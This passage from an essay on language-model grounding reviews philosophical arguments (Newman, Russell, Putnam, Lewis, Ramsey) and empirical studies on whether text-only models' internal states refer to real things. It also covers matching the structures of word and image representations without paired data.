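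A network could do the same in Othello, because a list of moves contains everything needed to predict the next legal move, but Othello-GPT computed a board and used it. Barenholtz's description fits the taxi networks better, since they predicted legal turns without a coherent map. Whether a network uses a world model therefore depends on the network, and we can't tell just from its producing one token at a time.

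### Why the roles attach to coconuts

Piantadosi and Hill say that if you have the right relationships between concepts, you can work out what a word refers to. This is true if you already know what some of the other words refer to. For example, if you can recognise letters and payments, you can recognise an unfamiliar kind of stamp. The octopus doesn't know what any of the words refer to, so it is in the same position as Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary.

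Even in logic, roles can leave two possibilities open. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with "true" and "false" in the right way. Suppose we find an unknown symbol ∗ that combines two unknown values, p and q, according to these rules:

| Rule | If p is true and q is false | If p is false and q is true |
|---|---|---|
| p ∗ p = p | true and true is true | false or false is false |
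| p ∗ q = q | true and false is false | false or true is true |
| q ∗ q = q | false and false is false | true or true is true |

The symbol could mean either "and" or "or", depending on which value, p or q, is "true". Adding a symbol for "not" wouldn't help, because it swaps p and q in both cases. We could choose between the two meanings if we knew that speakers usually say what is true, as Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen assume. But we couldn't learn from the speakers' honesty what they were talking about.

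A second octopus could tap a cable between two people playing a computer game about life on two islands, a game so realistic that the players send exactly the same messages as A and B. Both octopuses learn the same role for "coconut", but A and B use the word for a fruit, while the players, who have never touched a coconut, use it for an object in the game. So if the first octopus has a state that stands for the fruit, the role alone can't explain why, because the second octopus learned the same role.

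A defender of conceptual roles could reply that a role includes connections to perception and action, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman held. The islanders' concept would then differ from the players' because the islanders see coconuts, pick them up and eat them. But neither octopus could learn those connections from its cable.

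## Newman's objection that structure alone fits almost anything

The octopus on the telegraph cable and the one listening to the computer game learn the same relations between words, although only the islanders' messages are about fruit. A similar problem came up in the philosophy of physics in the 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that physics can tell us how the world is arranged, but not what the things in it are like in themselves.

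Russell assumed that we know the physical world only through its effects on our senses, and that different perceptions have different causes. So if we hear several notes of rising pitch, their causes must also differ, and we can assume that they form a corresponding series. But we can't infer that the causes resemble what we hear. Someone reasoning about light can use the difference between blue and red, but not "the blueness of blue". For the same reason, Russell thought that an inverted spectrum would be undiscoverable and harmless. He concluded that when we reason from perceptions to the world, "it is only structure that we can validly infer".

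Russell meant that two systems share a structure when their parts can be matched one to one in a way that preserves the pattern of relations among them, as with a metro diagram and its stations. The relations themselves can be very different. A gramophone record, for example, has the same structure as the music it plays.

The mathematician Max Newman attended the lectures behind the book and helped Russell with two of its chapters. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) found the distinction between structure and quality very attractive. He compared our knowledge of unperceived things, on Russell's view, to what we could tell a blind man about a picture. But he showed that if we know only the structure of unperceived things, we know almost nothing about them.

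### A chain of four objects

Suppose all we know about some world is that a relation arranges everything in it into a chain of four, 1–2–3–4. Each thing is related to its neighbours in the chain and to nothing else. Now take any four objects, such as a spoon, a cloud, a violin and a cat, and pair them with the four points in any order:

1 = violin, 2 = spoon, 3 = cat, 4 = cloud

Define a relation R that holds between two objects exactly when their points are neighbours. R holds between the violin and the spoon, the spoon and the cat, and the cat and the cloud, but between no other pair. The four objects therefore form a chain under R. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the objects with the points, and every one of them works. (Reversing a pairing gives the same relation, so there are 12 different relations with this structure.)

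The proof doesn't depend on what the objects are like or where they are. So to claim that some relation arranges everything in the world into a chain of four is only to claim that there are exactly four things.

A claim about a particular relation is more informative. Four objects form six pairs, and the objects in each pair either touch or don't, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of touching. Only 12 of these are chains. Learning that touching arranges the objects into a chain therefore rules out the other 52, none of which would be ruled out by learning only that some relation does so. The same argument works for more complicated structures. As Newman put it, any collection of things can have a given structure "provided there are the right number of them".

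Newman considered the reply that R isn't a real relation, just a list of pairs. He answered it with an example of four events named a, α, β and γ. Suppose we want a relation that holds between a and each of the others, but not among the others. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" does this, and it is more than a list. Anyone who already knows one structure of the world can use it to name the events and then invent relations like this to produce other structures.

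Russell's defender would therefore have to exclude trivial relations as well as fictitious ones. But if we know only which things a relation connects, we can't tell whether it is important. Importance would have to be a basic quality of the world that we can't analyse further, which Newman thought absurd.

Newman himself suggested that we directly understand what it means for two events to be close together in space and time, even if nobody perceives them. He called this relation "causal proximity". Saying that causal proximity gives the world a certain structure is a substantial claim, like the claim about touching. But we would then know something about the world besides its structure, and Newman pointed out that critics could ask why we don't directly know other things about it too.

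### Russell's answer

In an April 1928 letter to Newman, printed in *Logic, Topology and Physics* (Grattan-Guinness, 2012), Russell agrees that his statements about knowing only structure are "either false or trivial" and says he is somewhat ashamed of not noticing this himself. He explains that he hadn't really meant them and had always assumed that events we perceive can overlap in space and time with events we don't, and that overlapping is a relation we can perceive.

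Russell never published a reply. But Grattan-Guinness quotes Russell's 1948 book *Human Knowledge*, where he wrote that the relation that orders space-time must come from experience. Otherwise, saying that space-time has a certain geometry would have no substantial empirical content.

Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that Russell gave up much less than this suggests. On this reading, a remark in the letter about the number of things being finite should say "not finite", and Russell believed he could answer the objection without abandoning his view. The evidence for a missing "not" is weak, because Russell corrected the typed letter by hand and didn't add one. Landini also accepts that Russell relied on an assumption about how perceptions correlate with their causes. So on either reading, Russell relied on more than structure for knowledge of the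 world.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam, in *Realism and Reason* (1977), and later works, developed a similar argument about language. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that its simplest version uses a permutation, a rule that replaces each object in the world with another so that every object gets used exactly once. Suppose that the world contains only a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex and a parrot called Polly. Felix is asleep and Rex is watching Felix. We can then reinterpret the language as follows:

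| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the parrot |
| "Polly" | the parrot | the cat |
| "is asleep" | true of the cat only | true of the dog only |
| "is watching" | true of the dog and the cat, in that order | true of the parrot and the dog, in that order |

"Felix is asleep" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to the dog and "is asleep" is now true of the dog. "Rex is watching Felix" is also still true, and "Polly is asleep" is still false.

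This always works because the changes to names and to the words applied to them cancel out. If π(x) is the object that replaces x, a name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a word that was true of x is now true of π(x). Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. Sentences that combine simple ones with "and", "or" and "not" keep theirs because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep theirs, because the permutation still covers every object. A text-only model could therefore separate true sentences from false ones perfectly and still contain no information about which animal is Felix.

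A new interpretation of a sentence's words can keep its truth value the same in every possible situation, not just the actual one. Putnam gave an example in the 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History* by reinterpreting "A cat is on a mat". If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words have their usual meanings. In every other situation, they refer to things that make the sentence false, as it also is under the usual meanings.

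According to PhilPapers, Putnam meant the argument as a threat to metaphysical realism. He didn't conclude that we might be talking about cherries when we talk about cats. Metaphysical realism holds that even an ideal theory that fits all possible evidence could be false. But if any interpretation that makes our theory true is as good as any other, it is hard to see how an ideal theory could be false.

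Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument. Landini doubts that the argument has much to do with Russell, partly because Putnam relied on theorems about a limited kind of logic that Russell didn't use. But Lewis thinks the argument doesn't need such advanced theorems, because any set of objects with the same structure as one that fits a theory will also fit the theory, and a permutation produces such a set.

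### What could connect words to things

A description can fix what a new word refers to if the other words in it already have referents. Lewis points out that if we try to fix every word by description at once, many different choices of referents will make the whole theory true.

One proposal is to add that "cat" must refer to the animals that cause us to say "cat". Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with the rest. Lewis answered that the proposal requires words to actually be connected to cats. A true sentence about the connection can't replace it, just as a sign reading "This boat is tied to the dock" can't replace a rope. Similarly, statements about how words get their meanings can't connect a text-only model's states to the world, but a real connection could, even if no text described it.

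Lewis's preferred solution, adapted from G. H. Merrill, is that some things and properties are better candidates than others for what our words refer to. The best candidates are natural properties, such as mass and charge, which reflect real similarities between things. Cats and pencils are less natural, but still far more natural than most collections. Lewis's example of something at the unnatural extreme is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A good interpretation has to balance making what we say true against choosing natural referents. This counts against the new interpretation in the table, where "is asleep" is true of an animal that is wide awake.

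This solution requires us to believe that the world is divided into kinds, independently of how we describe it. Putnam called Lewis's favoured classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that discovering natural properties is already an aim of physics. Landini describes the dispute between Putnam and Merrill as something of a stalemate, because Putnam thinks our theories determine which properties count as physical. William Demopoulos further objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, that theories can also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural.

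Naturalness adds something to structure, but it depends on the things in the world, not on a speaker's contact with them. It could therefore help determine what a text-only model's states are about even if the model had no contact with the world. But it can't decide between equally natural candidates, such as the two termini that the end dot of a blank metro diagram could stand for.

### Keeping some words fixed

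We could also let observation fix the meanings of some words and use structure only for the rest. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a way to write theories like this, which replaces each theoretical term with "some property" or "some relation". Take this small theory about a village:

- Everyone who drank from the well carries a germ, and everyone who carries the germ is ill.

Replacing "carries the germ" gives:

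- There is some property that everyone who drank from the well has, and everyone who has it is ill.

The second version is false if anyone drank from the well and stayed healthy. But if everyone who drank is ill, it is true whether or not there are any germs, because the property could simply be having drunk from the well. The second version is therefore equivalent to the theory's observable consequence, that everyone who drank from the well is ill.

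Demopoulos and Michael Friedman made this point about theories in general in 1985, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If a theory is consistent and gets all the observable facts right, its Ramsey sentence is true as long as there are enough things in the world. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against exaggerating this result, because a Ramsey sentence can conflict with observation and so does more than specify how many objects exist. But beyond the claim that the theory fits what we observe, it adds only a condition on how many things there are.

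Defenders of Ramsey's approach can keep the meanings of more words fixed, including words that apply to both visible and invisible things. If "inside" keeps its ordinary meaning, "There is something tiny inside everyone who is ill" is a substantial claim about things we can't see. Demopoulos replied that the structural part of such a theory still adds only a condition on the number of things. In the example, the extra content comes from the word "inside", whose meaning we learned by looking into things like boxes and cupboards. Observation therefore adds something beyond structure by giving the speaker contact with the world. A text-only model has made no such observations, so it would have to get this contact from the people who wrote its training text.

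### Requiring causal links

The final option is to require a causal link between a word and what it refers to. Cherries don't normally cause people to say "cat", so this requirement rules out many strange interpretations. A causal link adds something beyond structure because it runs between a particular speaker and particular things. However, *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every theory that explains perception in causal terms. If so, a causal theory of reference can't simply assume that perception connects us to the right things.

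Causal links can also connect a term to the wrong thing. Lewis discusses Putnam's example of a brain that has always lived in a vat, where a computer supplies its experiences. When the brain thinks "Vienna", it can't be thinking of the Austrian city, because it has never had any connection with the city. The source of its "Vienna" thoughts is part of the computer program. By the same reasoning, a text-only model's "Vienna" might refer only to something in its text. Unlike the brain, the model has an indirect connection to the city, since many of the people who wrote its training text had been to Vienna or read the work of people who had, but the immediate cause of its internal states is still text.

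### How a rat uses its map

Theories of mental representation offer another answer to Newman, based on what a system does with a correspondence. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams notes broad agreement among supporters of such theories that a structural correspondence can make internal states represent something only if the system exploits it. To exploit a correspondence, the system must use it to carry out some task, and the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds.

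The best-known example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other, so connections between the cells mirror connections between the places. According to several models that Williams cites, a rat can use this network to plan a route without moving.

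Suppose a maze has five places. One route from A to the food at D goes through B and C, and a shorter one goes through E. In a simplified version of such a model, activity starts at the cell for D and spreads to its neighbours. It reaches the cell for A in two steps through E and in three through C and B, so the rat heads for E. This works because the strong connections between cells match the open passages in the maze. If someone blocks the passage between E and D and the connections don't change, the rat will still head for E, even though that route no longer leads to the food.

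We could also pair the same five cells with five towns connected by roads in the same pattern, or use Newman's method to invent a suitable relation among any five objects. But the rat's success at finding food depends on how well the cells match the maze, so closing a road between two towns wouldn't make the rat any worse at it.

The relation between the cells matters too. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which brain cells differ slightly in colour and their colours happen to mirror some relation among things in the world. The colours don't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Requiring exploitation therefore rules out arbitrary relations inside the system as well as outside it. It doesn't rule out every unwanted pairing, since an Othello network's success at predicting legal moves depends as much on its match with the reflected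 board as on its match with the actual one. This ambiguity is easier to resolve for a rat in a symmetrical maze, because each of its place cells becomes active at one end and not the other.

Accepting this answer means giving up the idea that structure alone is enough. The rat's cells represent the maze partly because the rat lives in it and needs food. But researchers can test the exploitation condition, unlike Lewis's appeal to natural properties.

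### Testing whether a language model uses a correspondence

To test a language model, researchers first have to find out whether it responds to relations between its internal states. Williams cites a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who asked language models for the capital of Poland after an example about France and Paris. In certain layers, the models added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers could also change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu" by adding the same vector while a model processed other prompts. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that a model might calculate the difference between its vectors for France and Paris and apply it to Poland, but admits that this goes beyond what the study showed.

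Even if a model uses such relations, they may not represent real countries and cities. The match could be a coincidence. Distances between the activity patterns of a frog's brain cells might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. Or, as with the maps of towns discussed earlier, the model's states might match the world only because they match which names occur together in text.

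These explanations make different predictions where text and geography disagree. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams proposes changing a model's internal states to more closely match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the statistics of the text, then comparing how well the model performs after each change. If matching the real pairs helps more, this is evidence that the model uses a correspondence with the world.

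Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment in 2023. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two language models, then shifted the models' activity towards or away from a city's true location. Shifting it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already close to their best possible performance. This is better evidence than a probe alone, but Williams points out that the researchers didn't make a similar change to the statistics of place names. The results therefore don't show which correspondence the models relied on.

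### When every task is about text

Applying the exploitation condition to text-only models raises a more basic problem. A rat in a maze has to find food, so its success depends on the maze's layout, whereas a text-only model's success may depend only on other text.

Williams illustrates this by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that continues to answer "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write. Whether it has succeeded depends on whether its task is to state facts or predict text.

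Williams thinks that what training rewarded determines a model's task, an idea the section on reference examines. On this view, a model trained only on next-token prediction has the task of predicting probable text. But it might still use a correspondence with the world. For example, to predict what someone with a poor knowledge of geography would write, it could start from the real capitals and work out which mistakes that person would make. The correspondence with real countries would then help explain its success, even though its task is only to predict text. Or it might go straight from names to names, without using anything that stands for the countries. Only experiments like those above can show which method a model uses.

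Williams has a stronger argument about models trained further on human feedback. If people reward true and helpful answers, producing true answers becomes part of the model's task, and matching the world can directly explain its success. This can hold even for a model limited to text, because the people who judge its answers supply the connection to the facts.

But people can reward an answer only for seeming true to them. Someone who hadn't heard about Kraków would also approve of "Warsaw", so the training might select for agreement with people's beliefs rather than with the facts. For most questions about capitals, people's beliefs match the facts. To find out which one a model relies on, researchers would need questions that the people giving feedback often got wrong.

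## Matching word and image representations without a dictionary

Newman's objection depends on our freedom to choose any relation among the objects. If the relation is already fixed on both sides, a structure may fit in only one way. For example, a language model might place three words at certain distances from each other, and an image model might do the same with three piles of unlabelled photographs, P, Q and R:

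| Words | Distance | Photographs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 2 | P, R | 2 |
| dog, airplane | 8 | P, Q | 8 |
| cat, airplane | 9 | Q, R | 9 |

Only one of the six ways to pair the words with the piles preserves all three distances. P and R are 2 apart, so they must contain the cats and dogs, which leaves Q for the airplanes. R is 9 from Q, so R contains the cats and P contains the dogs.

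The puzzle has only one solution because the triangle's sides all have different lengths. If cats and dogs were both 9 from airplanes, we could swap P and R without changing any distance. If all three distances were equal, all six pairings would fit. Opposite corners of the Othello board can be swapped in the same way, and more games don't make it possible to tell them apart.

Two real models never agree exactly, so a program has to look for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch, and that pairing may be wrong. If the image model placed dogs at a distance of 9 from airplanes and cats at a distance of 8, the pairing with the smallest mismatch would swap dogs and cats but still match airplanes correctly. Irregularities in a structure help only if they are larger than the disagreements between the two models.

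### Words, photographs and sounds

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether the world contains enough information for someone to learn the names of objects this way, without ever seeing an object and hearing its name together. They built one set of vectors from web text, based on which words occur near each other. They built a second from about nine million photographs, based on which objects appear in the same picture, and a third from about two million short sound clips.

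For a given pairing of words with objects, they listed the similarity between every two words, listed the similarity between the two corresponding objects, and calculated how well the lists agreed. They then sampled up to 10,000 pairings at each level of accuracy to see whether more accurate pairings had better agreement. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was 0.99 for text and photographs, and 0.92 for text and sounds.

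These results depended on having many concepts. For text and photographs, the correlation was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. In a larger vocabulary, each concept has more relations that set it apart. But the search also gets much harder, because 10 concepts can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, while for 300 concepts the number of ways has 615 digits. Roads and Love, who already knew the correct pairing, didn't attempt this search, but they showed that it would have a signal to follow.

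The signal is weakest for fine distinctions. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the agreement by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin. Some wrong pairings scored higher than the correct one.

Roads and Love's main experiment also didn't quite compare text with perception. The photograph vectors came from labels that people and programs had attached to the pictures, so they captured which objects appear together but not what the objects look like. Roads and Love also tried vectors from a network trained on unlabelled images, and still found fairly strong agreement with the text.

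### Søgaard's answer to the octopus

Bender and Koller considered a similar case in their paper on the octopus. They imagined a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and argued that it couldn't answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. In 2023 Søgaard replied that this is probably wrong. If the system's representations of the text and the photographs have similar structures, it could match them and learn what the words refer to.

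Søgaard illustrates this with a radio that has a one-pixel camera. The radio learns from talk shows which colour words people use in similar ways, and from the camera how colours are arranged. It can then match the two arrangements, unless the colours are all evenly spaced. This exception is too narrow, because a partial symmetry also allows more than one match, as when cats and dogs are equally far from airplanes. But Søgaard is right that an irregular enough colour space would allow only one match.

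The main evidence comes from *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023), which Søgaard co-wrote. The study compared 14 language models with 14 vision models. For each concept, the researchers averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs, and separately averaged a language model's vectors for the word in many sentences. They used 70% of the known image-word pairs to find the rotation that best aligned the image vectors with the word vectors, then tested it on the other 30%.

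In the best cases, the correct word was among the 100 of 79,059 candidates nearest to the rotated image vector about 64% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the words, this happened about 0.1% of the time. The 100 nearest words roughly correspond to a broad category, so many of these successes put a concept in the right region without identifying the exact word. Within each family of language models, larger ones matched the vision models better.

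Li and colleagues argue that language and vision models learn from independent data, so any similarity between them must come from the world. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so the similarity may partly reflect their interests. The vision models that matched best had also learned to sort photographs into categories named by people. Those trained without such labels matched less well, though still far above chance.

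The study matches text representations to image representations, but it uses a dictionary of many known pairs to do so. Its success shows that the two sets of representations have a similar structure, but not that anyone could have matched them without those pairs.

### Matching without known pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted the harder task. They averaged the vectors for each category, as above, but their program received only the distances among the images and the distances among the texts. It had to find the pairing π that minimises the total mismatch:

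Σᵢⱼ mismatch(Xᵢⱼ, Yπ(i)π(j))

Here Xᵢⱼ is the distance between image categories i and j, and Yπ(i)π(j) is the distance between the texts paired with them. Finding the best π is so hard that a leading commercial program failed on problems with fewer than 30 categories. Schnaus and colleagues developed a better search method and tried it with 33 vision models and 27 language models.

For many sets of categories, the program found a pairing much better than chance. In one demonstration, it classified photographs with some success without any labelled examples. But accuracy varied greatly with the choice of categories, so the researchers developed a way to select sets that were likely to work. These results are the clearest evidence that structure alone can sometimes connect words with images, although they don't show that the method works for a whole vocabulary.

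We also can't assume that all the shared structure came from training. When Schnaus and colleagues started with the correct pairing and gradually shuffled it, the similarity between the two sets of distances fell steadily, even with untrained networks. An untrained network still tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so some of the structure may already be in the photographs and texts.

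Matching two text models has worked much better. An embedding is a vector that a model computes for a whole passage, and embeddings from different models can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator called vec2vec on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages.

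The training had three goals: a second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, an embedding translated there and back should match the original, and translation should preserve the relations between passages. On new passages, the closest of 8,192 embeddings to the translation was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the models. Without translation, comparing embeddings from models with different underlying designs almost never identified the correct one. Results on hospital records, which were unlike the training text, ranged from 1% to 100%.

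Jha and colleagues show that separately trained text models can share a detailed structure, but they compared only representations of text. The closest they came to perception was testing CLIP, a model trained on images together with captions. They gave CLIP only text as input, and translation to and from it was correct between 0% and 72% of the time.

| Study | What it compared | Known pairs used to find the match? | From text to perception? |
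|---|---|---|---|
| Roads and Love | Words with objects and sounds | No search for a match | Mostly through labels |
| Li and colleagues | Words with images | Yes | Yes |
| Schnaus and colleagues | Texts with images | No | Yes, for some sets of categories |
| Jha and colleagues | Text embeddings with text embeddings | No | No |

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that such matches are possible because networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of one world, and networks come closer to representing that world as they become more capable.

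They argue that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so networks that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. They also expect larger networks to be better at finding the best solution and to tend toward simple solutions over complicated ones.

They prove a version of this for an idealised world made up of separate events, each with exactly one picture and exactly one description. In this world, a learner practises telling observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. Its best strategy is to make the similarity between two observations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

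PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If two events each have a probability of 0.1, they would occur together with probability 0.01 if unrelated. If the actual figure is 0.04, four times as high, their PMI is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, so a learner with only pictures and a learner with only descriptions arrive at the same similarities.

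The proof assumes a one-to-one pairing. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data aren't like this, since words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to draw. The proof also covers only learners trained on this particular task, not next-token predictors in general. Even in the idealised world, the similarities wouldn't distinguish two events with symmetrical roles, like wet and dry days in the honest and dishonest diaries.

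To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they used the vision model to find the ten most similar pictures, and the language model to find the ten captions most similar to the picture's own caption. If two of those ten captions belong to any of the ten similar pictures, the score is 0.2. The final score is the average over all the pictures, and chance would give about 0.01.

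Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, which suggests that lower log loss tends to go with a structure more like that of a vision model. But the highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues say it is an open question whether this counts as strong agreement. The test also isn't a blind match, because calculating the score requires knowing which caption belongs to which picture.

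They nevertheless conclude that a language model would have some kind of visual grounding even without data connecting text and images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of models have similar structures but rejects the claim that the models are converging on reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

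### Three tests from 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures give large models higher scores even when the representations being compared have nothing in common. Vectors with more dimensions produce more agreement by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result, so deeper models get more chances at a high score.

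To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions and found the score that shuffled data exceeded only 5% of the time. They subtracted this threshold from the real score and rescaled the result so that perfect agreement still scored 1. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares all the similarities in the collection at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on ten nearest neighbours. They conclude that models are converging only on which items are close neighbours, not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

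Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement between neighbourhoods is very detailed. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1%, so many have little in common with the original item beyond a broad category. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are much closer to the original. For a captioned picture of a car, the vision model might then find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

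When the collection grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models compared with each other still scored 0.35 to 0.62, so the larger collection can't explain the whole drop. The agreement between text and images was stable when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories, but not on how to arrange the things inside them.

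Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. Newer models with better results on reasoning and knowledge tests didn't have the higher scores that the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by how well the models predict text, so the result doesn't rule out a link between prediction and visual structure. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail explains only part of the gap.

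The third test comes from *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which questions the contrast between local and global structure. Gröger and colleagues' local measure depends only on which items are neighbours, while their global measures also use numerical similarities or distances. To separate global structure from numerical distance, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items but ignores exact distances. A program builds this tree by linking the two closest items, then repeatedly adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups until everything is connected.

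After the same correction, the trees of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance in all 204 pairs of models, and more capable models generally shared more. The researchers then gave less credit for a shared link if the two models disagreed about its length. At one strict setting, where a 1% disagreement reduced the credit to about 37%, only 5.8% of the neighbourhood agreement and 5.5% of the tree agreement remained, and the advantage of more capable models shrank. The researchers conclude that relations converge at both scales, while distances converge much less.

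However, the tree is less global than it sounds, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may be one reason the tree scores and neighbourhood scores were so closely correlated (0.968). You et al. also used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so their results don't show whether the shared relations would hold in a collection of millions.

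Text and images probably share enough structure for blind matching to tell cats from airplanes, but perhaps not one breed of cat from another. Matching every word would require more detailed agreement between current models than these tests have found.

### What a match can and cannot prove

Bender and Koller's system with text and photographs could, in principle, match words to pictures on its own. If it succeeded, it could learn to call dogs "dogs" without anyone telling it which pictures show dogs. This would refute the claim that text adds nothing to a system's ability to pick out objects, because the system would have relied mostly on the relations between words to make the match. But the system also had photographs, so it wasn't a text-only model.

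A text-only model has no photographs to compare with its words. In the experiments, researchers supply a vision model whose states already have some connection with dogs, through cameras and light. The matching program then extends that connection to the language model's word vectors. The program doesn't change the language model, so if the model's state for "dog" didn't refer to dogs beforehand, a successful match can't have made it do so.

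The result also depends on which second system the researchers choose. They could match the words of the octopus on the telegraph cable with photographs of the islands, and "coconut" would pair with the fruit. The octopus that listened to the computer game has learned exactly the same relations, so its words would match the island photographs just as well, but "coconut" would pair with a fruit that the players had never talked about. To get the right answer, the researchers would have to know in advance that its messages came from a game and use pictures from the game instead.

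*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further difficulty, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. Suppose a vision model has a state that responds to dogs and to foxes at dusk. The state might stand for dogs, so that the model is wrong about the foxes, or for anything that is either a dog or a fox at dusk, so that the model is never wrong. Another model that responded the same way would match it perfectly, but we couldn't tell from the match which account is right.

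A defender of Søgaard could reply that a match reveals reference that was already there. The Linear B tablets, for example, had been about sheep and olive oil for more than 3,000 years when Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. But they were about those things because Greek scribes had used the signs to keep accounts, not because the signs could be deciphered. If a text-only model's states already stand for dogs and coconuts, that must likewise be because of how the model acquired or uses them.

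## How a text-only model's states could refer to things

Philosophers have tried to explain how a text-only model's states could refer to things by appealing either to the training that shaped those states or to the community whose words the model learned. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to the training. Their "vector grounding problem" is how lists of numbers, which a program manipulates only by arithmetic, can refer to things in the world without depending on someone to interpret them.

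### Five meanings of "grounding"

Researchers who disagree about whether language models are grounded often mean different things by the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with something in the world | "Paris", or a map of Paris, with the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word with sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" with the remembered sound of a kick |
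| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation with another's | Two people checking that they mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | Words with a store of information | A medical program looking up symptoms in its rules |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. The other four kinds connect representations with each other, which doesn't explain how any of them connects with the world. Even Harnad's own solution, linking symbols to sensory representations, has this difficulty. A link between "horse" and a stored image of a horse stays inside the system, and we would still have to explain why the image is about horses. Words such as "and" may be an exception, because their meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words.

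### Linking a scene to a word

An experiment on one kind of grounding can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on transcripts of conversations with young children, including notes about what was happening, such as a child taking a book from their mother. They gave each word separate tokens for the notes and for speech, so at the start of training, "book" in a note was no more closely related to "book" in speech than to "horse" in speech.

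They then tested 100 common nouns. In one test, the network had to predict the next word after reading a note that a child had asked for a new book, then the child's words "I love this". For comparison, it read the same text with "toy" instead of "book" in the note. If the spoken token "book" had a probability of 2% after the "book" note and 0.5% after the "toy" note, the matching note would make it four times as likely, a gain of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

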